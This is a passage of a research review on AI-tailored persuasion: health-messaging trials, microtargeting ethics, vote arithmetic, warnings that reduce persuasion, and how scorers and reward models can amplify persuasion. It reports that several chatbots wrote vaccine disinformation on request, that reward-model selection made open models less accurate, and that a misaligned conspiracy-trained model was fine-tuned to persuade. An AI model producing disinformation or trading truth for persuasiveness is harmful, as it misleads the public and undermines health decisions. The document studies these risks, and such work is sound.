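In *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025), 54 people rated 941 messages encouraging exercise. Messages personalised by a language model averaged about 3.8 out of 5, and non-personalised messages about 2.7. But the study did not test untailored messages written by the model, so the gap could come partly or wholly from the model's writing rather than the tailoring. The ratings measured how well people received the messages, not whether they exercised.

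The same problem affects a larger trial of messages about bowel cancer screening. *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, which recruited 915 Americans aged 45 to 75 who had never been screened. Participants read an unrelated story, a medical journal's patient guide, or a GPT-4.1 message tailored to details such as their age and gender, or they talked to a GPT-4.1 chatbot that had the same details.

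On a 100-point scale, the AI message raised people's intention to take a stool test by 12.9 points compared with the story, the chatbot by 13.8 and the patient guide by 7.5. Neither form of AI did better than the guide at raising intentions to have a colonoscopy, a more invasive examination. The AI message's 5.4-point advantage over the guide for the stool test combines the effects of GPT-4.1's writing and the tailoring. The AI messages also differed in content, relying heavily on family responsibility and the example of other people and rarely mentioning cost or insurance. Sehgal and colleagues did not measure whether anyone went for screening.

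### Trials that counted vaccinations

In a second trial, some of the same researchers followed people long enough to see whether intentions became vaccinations. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, randomly assigned 1,297 parents in the US, Canada and the UK to one of four groups. One group received nothing and one read official health information. The other two talked to GPT-4o for at least three minutes. It replied in its usual style to one of these groups and gave the other shorter, more conversational replies. The prompt told GPT-4o each parent's main reason for not vaccinating their child.

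The official information did at least as well as the tailored conversations. It raised intentions by 0.53 standard deviations, compared with 0.48 for the usual style and 0.33 for the conversational one. After 45 days, only the official information still had an effect (0.17 standard deviations). None of the three increased the number of parents who said their child had received the vaccine. However, only 82 children in the whole trial had received it, so the researchers could have missed a modest increase.

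Parents were also more likely to abandon the chatbots. In the two chatbot groups, 39 and 33 people started the survey but did not give a final answer, compared with nine in the group that read official information. Alison Buttenheim, one of the researchers, said in Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools* that "Vaccination is more than a communication problem". Parents also need time, money and access to a doctor.

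An American trial, *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents’ HPV Vaccine Intent*, had a more favourable result. Sehgal and colleagues report that conversations with a GPT-4-based chatbot raised parents' intentions to vaccinate their children against HPV more than an official brochure did. But parents spent much longer with the chatbot, and the researchers measured intentions in the same session.

A chatbot for parents increased HPV vaccination among girls in a trial in China. In *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 180 school classes to usual care or to two weeks' access to a GPT-4 chatbot that drew its answers from a database checked by experts. Among the 2,671 parents in the analysis, 7.1% of those with the chatbot had their daughter vaccinated or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% of those with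 usual care. Most of these were bookings. According to official records, 17 girls in the chatbot group (1.3%) and one in the usual-care group (0.1%) received the vaccine within the two weeks.

Parents' stated willingness to vaccinate did not rise, so a survey of attitudes would have missed the effect. The chatbot may have helped parents who were already willing to vaccinate to act. Almost half of the parents with access consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 18% of the others. But the researchers also sent the chatbot group the link every four days, which would have reminded them about the vaccine. The trial therefore compared parents who got both the chatbot and reminders with parents who got neither, so it cannot show how much of the effect came from tailoring.

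A small study in Hong Kong had similar results. Wang, Tsang and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness, Usability, and Acceptability of ChatGPT With Retrieval-Augmented Generation (SIV-ChatGPT)*, gave 45 people aged 65 or over a GPT-4o chatbot that answered questions about flu vaccination. Within three months, 15 of them got the vaccine, compared with eight of 55 people in a separate study. The researchers did not assign people to the two groups at random, so those who agreed to try the chatbot may already have been more interested in vaccination.

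The closest test of how tailoring affects actual vaccine uptake used a chatbot without a language model. *A Hybrid Chatbot to Promote Pneumococcal Vaccination Among Older Adults* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied 374 people in Hong Kong who had never had the free vaccine against pneumococcal disease, a common cause of pneumonia. Half received a standard video through a chatbot once a month for four months. The chatbot first asked the other half whether they intended to get vaccinated. It then sent people with no intention a video about the danger of the disease, people who were considering it a video about the vaccine's safety, and people who were ready the addresses and opening hours of nearby hospitals.

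A year after the programme ended, 29.4% of the tailored group and 18.7% of the standard group had receipts for the vaccine, a gap of nearly 11 points (95% interval 2 to 19). Some of the gap may be because the tailored group's chatbot answered questions immediately, while the standard group waited for staff to reply. Even so, the result suggests that asking people how ready they are could be more useful than guessing from their age or gender. The University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers Will Use AI to Help Boost HPV Vaccine Confidence* describes a chatbot that Nan and colleagues are building to tailor information to parents' specific concerns.

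### Checking a tailored reminder before sending it

Suppose a regional health agency has a model write separate flu reminders for men and women. The men's version reads "Your flu vaccine is due. Book your appointment today." The women's version reads "You might like to consider whether a flu vaccine could be right for you." Neither contains a false claim, so a fact-checker would pass both. Research on HPV vaccination reviewed by Nan found that clear recommendations that assume the patient will go ahead improve acceptance. Islam found that three older models hedged more with women. If the agency's model does the same, fewer women may get vaccinated.

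The agency should first ask whether there is a medical reason for the difference. If there isn't, it can send everyone the direct version. To measure how much the wording matters, it can run a pilot with 10,000 women and 10,000 men before the main campaign, sending each version to a random half of each group and counting vaccinations six weeks later. The figures below are invented.

| Group | Direct reminder | Hedged reminder | Difference |
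|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 43% | 40% | 3 points |
| Men | 38% | 35% | 3 points |

Both differences have a 95% interval from about 1 to 5 points, so the direct reminder very probably works better for both women and men. If the agency had sent the model's drafts unchanged, 40% of women and 38% of men would have come. Women in this example are more likely to come whatever the text says, so a manager who saw only those two figures might conclude that women were doing well. The agency can see the harm only by comparing the two wordings within the same group. In a campaign to 200,000 women, the hedged version would lead to about 6,000 fewer vaccinations than the direct one.

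A pilot works less well for small groups. With 500 people per version, the agency could reliably detect only gaps of about nine points or more. For speakers of a minority language, the agency would have to rely more on a fluent reader to compare the versions for directness and content.

Health services can build tests of different messages into their reminder systems. In *The AuTOMATIC trial*, Currie, Totterdell and colleagues (2026) ran an automated randomised trial of text reminders to see which content and timing got more children vaccinated on time.

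An agency should also check how hard its messages are to read. In the screening trial by Sehgal and colleagues, the AI messages required about a ninth-grade reading level, normally reached at age 14 or 15, and the patient guide was only slightly harder. When Chuan and colleagues asked GPT-4o for brief, easy answers, the reading level fell from grade 11 to grade 7.

Checking a sample of messages for errors is useful but leaves some risk. Two clinicians reviewed 100 AI messages from the screening trial and found all of them accurate and appropriate. The true error rate could still be as high as 3%, which would mean 3,000 faulty messages in a campaign that sends 100,000 different ones. An agency can avoid most of this risk by having the model write a few versions, rather than a new message for each patient, and having staff read them all in full.

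### False health claims for particular groups

People who want to discourage vaccination can use models to write tailored messages too. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (Baydili, Tasci and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which researchers had models produce health disinformation, meaning false claims intended to deceive. In one, Menz and colleagues used a publicly available model to produce 102 articles about vaccines and e-cigarettes, totaling more than 17,000 words, in 65 minutes. In another, which they also reported to developers, models wrote disinformation for groups such as parents or older people, with scientific-looking references and invented testimonials from patients and doctors.

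Some products refuse such requests much more reliably than others. In *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*, Modi, Alex and colleagues (2026) sent 90 requests to each of six popular chatbots in November 2025, covering six false claims, including that vaccines cause autism. Two chatbots never produced disinformation, while the other four did so for 60% to 73% of the requests.

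Newer models do not always refuse more reliably. Since a similar test in 2023, two products had become stricter on one kind of request and another had become less strict. Most of the six products now run newer models, so their refusal rates may have changed again. The results also don't show whether naming a particular audience makes a product more or less likely to refuse.

A model that writes false claims for every group may not persuade anyone. Baydili and colleagues distinguish between producing a claim, spreading it, convincing readers, changing their behaviour and harming their health, and find little evidence on the last two. In one experiment they review, 697 people judged short social media posts and were more likely to believe false posts by GPT-3 than those by human writers. In another, exposure to online misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines reduced people's intention to get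 vaccinated, but that does not show that AI-written claims would have an effect of the same size.

Neither experiment compared a false claim tailored to its reader with an untailored version. If tailoring adds as little here as it does in political persuasion, the main danger is a convincing false claim that reaches many people, whether or not it is tailored. In one respect, discouraging vaccination with a false claim is also easier than encouraging it with a reminder, because a parent with doubts doesn't have to do anything to leave a child unvaccinated. A parent who wants the HPV vaccine for a child may have to pay for it and wait months for an appointment, as many in Hou and colleagues' trial did.

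## The social harms at issue, and whether small effects make them unimportant

Microtargeting can wrong people even when it changes few minds, because critics object to its methods as well as its results. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues accept that it can also bring campaigns closer to what voters care about and draw more people into politics. Savings like those of the farmers' party in their example matter most to small parties that can't afford television. But a party could use the same tools to mislead voters by posing as a one-issue party, with a different issue for each person.

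### Harm from the method and harm from the result

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) distinguishes two kinds of harm from manipulation. Process harm lies in the method, which bypasses a person's ability to reason and is therefore wrong even if it fails. Outcome harm occurs only if the manipulation succeeds and leaves the person worse off.

If the flu clinic sends its frightening photograph to anxious patients, the process harm is the same whether they delete the message or book an appointment. Those who book may be better off for having the vaccine, even though the method was wrongful.

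Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India, in which Gemini 3 Pro argued for one side of a question about public policy, finance or health. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not reliably predict how much it changed people's beliefs or behaviour, so a low persuasion score is not evidence that a model's methods are fair.

The distinction also helps to sort the other common objections to microtargeting.

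| Objection | What is wrong with the method | Who may end up worse off |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of autonomy | It bypasses people's reasoning | People who act against their own interests |
| Data without real consent | It profiles people who never agreed | People whose private traits become known |
| Contradictory promises | It deceives voters | Voters who get a policy they opposed |
| Exclusion and discouragement | It may try to keep people from voting | Groups that parties can then ignore |
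| Stereotyped messages | It treats a person as a typical group member | People who get less useful information |
| Loss of trust | Nothing beyond the objections above | Public bodies, and people who stop listening to them |

### Autonomy

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum make the best-known argument about autonomy in *Online Manipulation* (2018). They define manipulation as hidden influence that subverts a person's power to decide. They argue that information technology makes such influence easier and possibly more damaging, and that the people it affects lose some of their autonomy. They also argue, both there and in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), that the damage extends beyond the individual because liberal democracy depends on respect for autonomy.

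Chatbots can influence people through instructions those people don't see. Before their main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot. They gave it hidden instructions to present social media favourably to some participants and to weigh the pros and cons with others. Among 2,922 people, the favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 standard deviations remained three weeks later.

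*Autonomy and online manipulation* argues that someone can fall for manipulation and still be fully autonomous, so anyone who claims that a technology reduces autonomy has to show it with evidence. For example, a voter who is alarmed by a misleading crime advert may still be able to question it and change her mind. The objection is good, but it does not address the process harm, because a lie is wrong even if the listener could have seen through it.

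Mitchell and Douglas (2024) argue in *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online* that even persuasion by reasons and evidence can be wrong in itself, although other considerations may outweigh the wrong. They also argue that online platforms are especially conducive to this kind of wrongful persuasion. If they are right, a rule against manipulation would miss some wrongful influence.

### Personal data without real consent

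Targeting requires information about people, and the argument from consent is that they cannot give informed consent to its use. Most people don't know what platforms have collected about them or what software can infer from it, including traits they prefer to keep private, such as sexual orientation. On this argument, using the data wrongs them whether or not the advert works. Carrella and colleagues add that the knowledge is one-sided, since platforms know a great deal about users who don't know what the platforms hold.

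Defenders of targeting can answer that people predict each other's wishes all the time without asking. A canvasser who sees a child's bicycle in the drive and brings up schools has done nothing wrong. Many people also like the personalised services that their data makes possible. Carrella and colleagues describe an "acceptability gap", meaning that people find these services more acceptable than the data collection behind them.

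The canvasser comparison is weaker for large systems. A person can see what the canvasser saw and correct a wrong guess, but cannot inspect a profile held by a company they have never heard of. Platforms can even build "shadow profiles" of people who have no account, which no user's consent can cover. Politics also seems to be a special case. *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising* (Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues, 2021) cites surveys in several countries which found that people across the political spectrum disapprove of opaque targeting based on sensitive traits.

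In *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, Benn and Lazar argue that objections about privacy, exploitation and manipulation are all more convincing when they concern the whole system instead of a single encounter. They see the underlying problem as one of legitimacy, because a company that can steer millions of people has power that nobody elected it to hold, even though one tailored advert may have little effect on one reader.

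### Contradictory promises

When only the sender and the recipient see a message, opponents and journalists cannot challenge it. A party could promise drivers a cut in fuel tax and promise environmentalists a rise. Carrella and colleagues point out that some of those promises must be insincere. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues worry about a party that presents itself to each voter as a one-issue party. Even if all its promises were true and consistent, each voter would have a false picture of its priorities. After the election, nobody could say which policies the voters had chosen.

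Politicians told different audiences different things long before the internet, and it is not dishonest to emphasise grants when addressing students and family aid when addressing parents. Online adverts may be easier to check than doorstep promises, since readers can share screenshots and Meta keeps a public library of political adverts. There is also little sign that parties tailor adverts to chosen audiences much. The German parties in Gahn and Kruschinski's study rarely targeted an audience with content tailored to it.

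These arguments are weaker when applied to AI conversations. A texting bot's answers don't appear in an advert library, and a campaign that holds 10,000 conversations may not read them all. The bot could make contradictory promises that nobody intended. Voters would be just as misled, but it would be harder to say who had deceived them.

### People left out or discouraged from voting

*Exclusionary microtargeting* draws attention to the people whom advertisers deliberately block from seeing an advert, while most discussion of microtargeting concerns those who receive it. A campaign gains most by contacting people who might vote and might change their minds, so it has little reason to spend money on people it expects not to vote. If those people hear nothing from any party, they have less reason to vote, and the parties learn less about what they want.

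Every campaign leaves somebody out. A poster in one town does not reach people in the next, and people whom the farmers' party ignores can still read its manifesto. Exclusion becomes a serious harm when all the main parties use similar data and ignore the same people. In *A Too Intimate Internet*, Mitchell (2024) argues that targeting an audience very precisely can raise moral problems even when the content is innocuous.

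Discouraging people from voting is a clearer wrong. In 2016, the Trump campaign allegedly showed African-American voters adverts about Hillary Clinton's past remarks to keep them from voting for her. The alleged aim of lowering turnout in one racial group makes this objectionable, even though reminding voters of what a candidate said is ordinary negative campaigning. The evidence that such adverts reduce turnout is suggestive but weak, as Kim and colleagues' comparison of Facebook users showed.

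A harm to one group can also disappear in an average. Suppose a message lowers turnout by one percentage point in a group that makes up a tenth of the electorate and does not affect anyone else. Overall turnout then falls by only 0.1 percentage points, which may be too little for a survey to detect.

### Stereotyped or weaker messages

A model that hedges more with women, as the three models in Islam's study did, may lead them to make worse decisions than men do. A reader might also reasonably object to a message that assumes what she cares about because of her age or sex, even if it does her no practical harm.

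The main reply is that group traits are often relevant, as age is to the danger from flu. The measured differences in tone were also modest, and nobody has shown that they changed what readers did. But people can be worse off without believing anything false, because those whose version omits the side effects know less, whatever they decide.

### Trust in public bodies

People may be less willing to believe a health agency that profiles them, even when its advice is good. Research by Dobber in the Netherlands, summarised by openresearch.amsterdam, partly supports this concern. The Dutch public viewed political microtargeting fairly negatively, and people who worried more about privacy disliked it more. The summary describes this as a downward spiral that would be worrying if it turned people away from democracy.

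The last step is only a possibility, because people can dislike a campaign method without losing faith in elections, and worried people may just be more critical of everything that involves data. Still, the harm could be greater for a health agency than for a candidate, who may need support only once. The agency needs people to listen again next winter, and one misjudged campaign could make every later one less effective.

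### From people reached to votes

If tailoring adds less than half a point in the largest survey experiments and campaigns in ordinary use achieve even less, one might conclude that the risk is small. This doesn't follow for process harms, because a party that deceives a million people has wronged them even if none of them changes their vote. It is a serious objection to claims about outcomes, however, and some simple arithmetic shows how far it goes:

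votes gained = people reached × share who engage × share of those who switch

Suppose a campaign reaches 1,000,000 people, 5% of them engage with it, and 0.4% of those who engage switch to its candidate. The campaign gains 1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.004 = 200 votes. The table changes one part of this invented example at a time.

| Case | Reached | Engage | Switch | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 1,000,000 | 5% | 0.4% | 200 |
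| Fewer engage | 1,000,000 | 0.9% | 0.4% | 36 |
| More of them switch | 1,000,000 | 5% | 5% | 2,500 |
| National audience | 20,000,000 | 5% | 0.4% | 4,000 |
| Town election | 20,000 | 5% | 0.4% | 4 |

The second row uses roughly the reply rate of the Wisconsin texting campaign. Each voter who switches from the rival candidate changes the margin by two votes, so 200 switches change it by 400. That could decide a very close state election but few others. Small elections are not necessarily easier to swing, because the number of people a campaign can reach shrinks along with the margin.

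Messages vary more in reach than in persuasiveness. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. An organisation that already has a huge audience may therefore be a greater risk than a small group with a better model.

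Chen and colleagues made a similar calculation in their 2025 framework, using real data on engagement. They paid for Meta adverts that invited people to talk to a political chatbot and offered them $1 to do so. Of 8,253 people who saw the advert, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. At that rate, showing the advert to 130 million Americans would produce about 1.1 million conversations. The researchers assumed a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, based on their survey experiment, and arrived at 57,000 votes. That is about 440 per million people reached, roughly twice the invented starting figure.

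Chen and colleagues also estimated that winning a vote would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with a conventional video advert. The video estimate depends heavily on how much of an advert's effect in a survey would survive in the real world. The 12 experts they asked gave answers from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. To be cautious, the researchers used 1%. With the median, a vote won through the video would cost about $7. The researchers applied no such discount to the chatbot, although the people it reached through Meta seemed less willing to engage than the survey participants. The figures therefore don't show that chatbots are the cheaper way to win votes.

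### When campaigns cancel out

The arithmetic so far assumes that only one side campaigns. If the rival also gains 200 votes, neither candidate benefits. If one side gains 300 and the other 200, the net gain is 100. A method may therefore change few results if every party can buy it, but it is more dangerous if only one side, or only a platform's owner, can use it.

AI persuasion may also replace other persuasion that people would have encountered, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how often this happens. If a chatbot wins 200 votes, but the campaign funds it by cancelling doorstep visits that would have won 150, the net gain is 50 votes.

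Microtargeting by rival campaigns can make the electoral process worse even when the effects on votes cancel out, because the other harms add up. If two parties both profile voters without consent, twice as many organisations hold the data, and if both deceive people, more people are deceived.

### Why points on an attitude scale are not votes

The 0.4% in the invented example can't be compared with the 0.43-point gain from tailoring that Hackenburg and colleagues measured. The 0.4% is the share of people who change their vote, while the 0.43 points is an average shift on a 100-point scale.

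Suppose 1,000 people rate a candidate on such a scale and vote for her if their rating is above 50. A message then raises every rating by four points. She gains 40 votes if 40 people had ratings just below 50, but none if everyone was either below 40 or already above 50. The number of votes gained depends on both the average shift and how many people are close to changing sides.

In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the apparent size of the effect depended on how it was measured. The 21-point shift from the open conversation was on a single question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, with neutral answers counted as votes against. On a five-point scale about basic income, the same conversation moved people by 0.49 points. The covert arguments moved them by 0.05 points on that scale, and the 95% interval for their effect on the payment question ran from −1.6 to 3.7 percentage points.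 On a subject such as abortion, where more people have firm views than on basic income, the same average shift would probably change fewer answers.

Even a real change of mind about a policy may not change someone's vote, because people choose candidates partly out of party loyalty and may disagree with their candidate on several issues. Chen and colleagues' estimate of 57,000 votes is based on people who came to support lower college fees for illegal immigrants, so the number of votes for an actual candidate would probably be lower.

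The same problem affects an often-cited argument that small effects matter. Simchon and colleagues simulated 100,000 responses to political adverts and estimated that matching the adverts to people's personalities would persuade 2,490 more people, and that going from the worst possible match to the best would persuade 11,405 more. They concluded that such numbers could have a substantial impact because a fraction of a percentage point often decides elections. But the simulation counted people as persuaded if they would rate the advert itself above the midpoint of a five-point persuasiveness scale, and it assumed that everyone saw the advert. If the 2,490 were votes, the adverts would be more than 120 times as effective per person reached as the campaign in the invented example.

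Small effects make it unlikely that tailoring alone will change the result of a national election, and much less likely if both sides use it. The risk is greatest when an election is very close and one side reaches far more people. Assessing the other harms requires separate evidence of, for example, who was left out or what a bot promised, which vote totals cannot provide.

### Can people learn to notice targeting?

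People who recognise targeting might be better able to resist it, and the influence would at least no longer be hidden. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues tested whether a short exercise could teach people to spot it. They showed 284 British women aged 18 to 40 ten beauty adverts, five written for extraverts and five for introverts, and asked which ones targeted their own personality. About half of the women had first taken an eight-question test of extraversion and learned their result. These women classified 90% of the adverts correctly, compared with 64% among those who had taken an unrelated test and the 50% expected from guessing.

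A second experiment with 544 people showed that knowing which trait advertisers were using did not help much unless people also thought about their own personality. Those who took the extraversion test without learning their result got 83% right. Those who only read a description of extraversion got 72%, about the same as people who read about an unrelated trait (70%).

The task was easier than spotting targeting in daily life, because participants knew that every advert was aimed at some personality type and had to consider only one trait. The researchers measured whether people could recognise targeting, not whether they resisted it.

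Carrella and colleagues tested resistance directly by using a pop-up to tell people that an advert seemed to be in a style that would appeal to them, probably because of microtargeting. Participants rated the persuasiveness of political adverts from 1 to 5. Some adverts matched their openness to new experiences, and others suited the opposite personality.

| Study | Participants | Mismatched | Matched, with warning | Matched, no warning |
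|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 666 | 2.47 | 2.66 | 2.68 |
| 2a | 432 | 2.59 | 2.71 | 2.74 |
| 2b | 669 | 2.65 | 2.76 | 2.84 |

The pop-up warning probably helped slightly, but most of the advantage from matching survived. The warning made a statistically significant difference only in the last study, and Carrella and colleagues' best estimates are that it removed about 12%, 22% and 37% of the advantage in the three studies. They concluded that its effect was practically zero in all three, which is a little too strong. They treated any effect smaller than 0.126 points as negligible, but the whole advantage was only 0.15 to 0.22 points in their models, so a warning could remove more than half of it and still count as negligible.

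### A warning that worked better

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had much more success with a warning about chatbots. Before talking to a language model, some participants read that these models can sound confident, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively. In the first study, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The models usually argued against the participant's initial view.

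Across both studies, people who read a warning changed their views 48% less than people who did not, with a 95% interval from 37% to 60%. In the second study, some participants also learned which side the model would argue for, but this made no detectable difference.

The 48% is an average of the percentage reductions on different topics. On a 100-point scale, people who saw no warning moved by 8.4 points on average, and the warnings reduced that change by about 2.1 points. That suggests a reduction closer to a quarter, although the 8.4 figure is very uncertain. Either reduction is a large benefit from a warning of a few sentences.

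The two warnings may have worked differently because of what they told people. Carrella and colleagues suggest that participants could have taken the pop-up as confirmation that an advert suited them, while the chatbot warning gave people a reason to doubt the evidence. The teams also measured different outcomes, as one asked people to rate adverts and the other measured changes in their opinions.

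Revealing that the speaker is an AI seems to do little to reduce persuasion. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued about immigration while presenting itself as either an AI or a human. The difference in persuasion was 0.00 points on a five-point scale immediately afterwards and 0.02 five weeks later. A law requiring bots to identify themselves can prevent deception about who is speaking, but it may not make voters harder to persuade.

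Warnings could do harm if they made people distrust useful AI. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in general trust in AI; the estimated drop was 0.8 points out of 100. They did not test whether a warning would also weaken honest persuasion, such as a clinic's chatbot correcting a false belief about vaccines.

They also did not vary whether the model had personal information, so it is unclear whether the warning would reduce the gain from tailoring. People may stop noticing a warning that appears before every conversation. A campaign that wants to mislead voters has no reason to display one, so it would have to come from someone else, such as the messaging platform or an election authority.

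## How a tool that measures persuasion can be used to increase it

To measure how persuasive a model is, researchers have to score its messages, and anyone who can score messages can also send only the highest-scoring one. Tools for measuring persuasion are therefore dual use, meaning they can be used both to protect people and to harm them. How much a misuser gains depends largely on how well the scores predict how real people respond. General-purpose AI judges predict this badly, but a scorer trained on tens of thousands of real conversations made one small model about 50% more persuasive.

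### The gain from picking the best draft

Suppose the flu clinic has a model write 12 drafts of its reminder. Some would bring in more patients than others, and the SD of their true effects is one percentage point. The clinic can't see the true effects, but it has a scorer, such as a computer program or a panel of readers, that gives each draft a number. If it sends the draft with the highest number, its expected advantage over a randomly chosen draft is:

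expected gain = r × s × c(n)

Here r is the correlation between the scores and the true effects (1 for a perfect scorer, 0 for a useless one), s is the spread of the true effects, and n is the number of drafts. The last term, c(n), is the expected maximum of n random draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with a mean of 0 and an SD of 1.

If the scores and true effects follow bell curves, the top score is on average c(n) SDs above the mean score. But part of any high score is error, so a draft that scores one SD above the mean is only r × s points better than average. Multiplying this by c(n) gives the formula.

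For 12 drafts, c is about 1.63. If r is 0.5, the clinic gains 0.5 × 1 × 1.63, or about 0.8 points, which is about 80 extra vaccinations among 10,000 patients. A group that wanted to discourage vaccination could run its own drafts through the same scorer and send the lowest-scoring one.

The table gives the expected gain in points when s is one point.

| Drafts | c(n) | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
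|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 12 | 1.63 | 0.16 | 0.81 | 1.63 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.32 | 1.62 | 3.24 |

Language models can write extra drafts at almost no cost, but picking the top-scoring draft from 1,000 instead of 12 only doubles the gain in persuasion. If a scorer's ratings correlate with actual persuasion at r = 0.1, picking from 1,000 drafts is barely better than picking from two with a scorer at r = 0.5. A poor scorer is therefore of little use to a propagandist, a clinic that wants a better reminder, or a safety team trying to work out which messages are dangerous.

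### How much real messages differ, and who can tell

*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) gives realistic values of s. It covers 146 experiments in which Democratic and other left-leaning US campaigns tested 617 adverts on more than 500,000 people through a company called Swayable. The average advert moved vote choice by 2.3 points in the 2018 elections, 1.2 in the 2020 races below the presidential level and 0.8 in the 2020 presidential race. The standard deviations of the true effects were 1.5, 0.5 and 0.3 points respectively.

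With these values, using a perfect scorer to choose from 12 adverts would add 2.4, 0.8 and 0.5 points, and using a scorer with an r of 0.5 would add half as much. The experiments measured opinions straight after people watched an advert, and Hewitt and colleagues expect much smaller effects in a real campaign. But even the perfect scorer's smallest gain is more than half the effect of an average advert in the same race.

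People are poor at picking the most persuasive messages by judgement alone. Hewitt and colleagues found that common theories, such as that negative adverts or adverts with new facts work better, explained very little. Features that predicted success in 2018 did not do so in 2020. Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) describes a study in which campaign professionals and members of the public predicted the effects of 172 messages on 21 issues. The professionals did no better than the public, and neither group did much better than chance, according to Cosmos' *No-one is good at judging spin*.

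A randomised experiment is a far better scorer, although sampling error limits it too. Suppose a campaign shows each of 12 drafts to 500 people whose opinions have an SD of 25 points. The sampling error in each draft's average is 25 ÷ √500, or about 1.1 points. The correlation between measured and true effects is then:

r = s ÷ √(s² + error²)

If s is one point, r is about 0.67 and the campaign gains 1.1 points from a test on 6,000 people. If s is 0.3, as in the 2020 presidential race, r falls to 0.26 and the gain to about 0.1 points. The gain shrinks when messages differ less, both because choosing a better message adds less and because the differences are harder to detect.

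Well-funded campaigns already buy such tests. The company Swayable worked in 20 of the 36 closest House races before the 2022 election, up from 6 of 30 in 2018. It says in *Six insights for building winning campaigns in 2026* that it tested messages for the overwhelming majority of congressional campaigns in battleground districts in 2025. In simulations by Hewitt and colleagues, campaigns did best when they spent over 10% of their media budget on experiments. The benefit goes mainly to rich campaigns, which can afford to show the winning advert to millions of people. Software that could replace the people who take part in these tests would make the biggest difference to those who can't afford to pay participants.

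### Language models as judges

A general-purpose language model is the cheapest replacement, but so far a weak one. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested eight models on 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and mark any reply that changes it. In each pair, one reply had changed the poster's mind and the other had not. The models played the poster and judged each reply separately. They were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

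The models' agreement with the real posters, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5, on a scale where 1 is perfect. This measure isn't identical to r, but if r were 0.178, choosing from 12 drafts would add about 0.3 points when s is one point. The models also favoured replies that stayed close to the original post, although people were more often persuaded by replies that brought in new material. Polling several models might not help much, because they agreed with one another considerably more than with people.

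Researchers can build a better judge by training it on arguments that are known to have persuaded people. *A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection* (2025) did this with data from the same forum. It combines a language model's ratings of features such as interest and shareability to predict which arguments will change someone's mind. The paper proposes using the predictor to detect influence campaigns and moderate content, but the people running those campaigns could also use it to choose their posts.

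### A reward model trained on real conversations

Hackenburg and colleagues built a scorer from their own measurements and showed that it can make a chatbot more persuasive. They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations from their first experiment, along with participants' opinions before and after. The resulting reward model predicts from the conversation so far how much a reply will shift the listener's opinion. In later experiments, a chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the reward model picked one to send.

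Using the scorer increased the persuasive effect of two open models, whose weights anyone can download, by 2.32 percentage points on average. The smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, went from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. However, the full system still depended on a large model, because the scorer was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained through OpenAI's commercial service.

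A single choice among 12 replies would gain 2.32 points only if r × s were about 1.4. Even with a perfect scorer, the replies would have to differ almost as much as the 2018 adverts did. But the reward model chose a reply at every turn, so smaller gains could add up over a conversation.

Selection helped the leading commercial models much less. It made no difference in the second experiment and added 0.80 points in the third, for a combined gain of 0.63. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, so s in the formula is smaller and the scorer has less to choose between. All the candidates at each turn also followed the same instructions, and choosing between replies written under different instructions might raise the gain.

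The open models became less accurate as they became more persuasive. With the reward model, they made 1.15 more factual claims per conversation, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 percentage points. The reward model was trained to predict changes of opinion, and this training did not favor true claims over equally persuasive false ones.

Training the open models to imitate successful conversations was less effective. Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned them on about 9,000 highly persuasive examples, which made their claims more accurate by 4.89 points but did not significantly increase persuasion. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), fine-tuning on persuasive texts worked better on a misaligned model trained on conspiracy material, raising the average change in participants' attitudes from 0.103 to 0.178. Then training the model to prefer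 the better of two responses brought no significant gain.

### Training against a simulated listener

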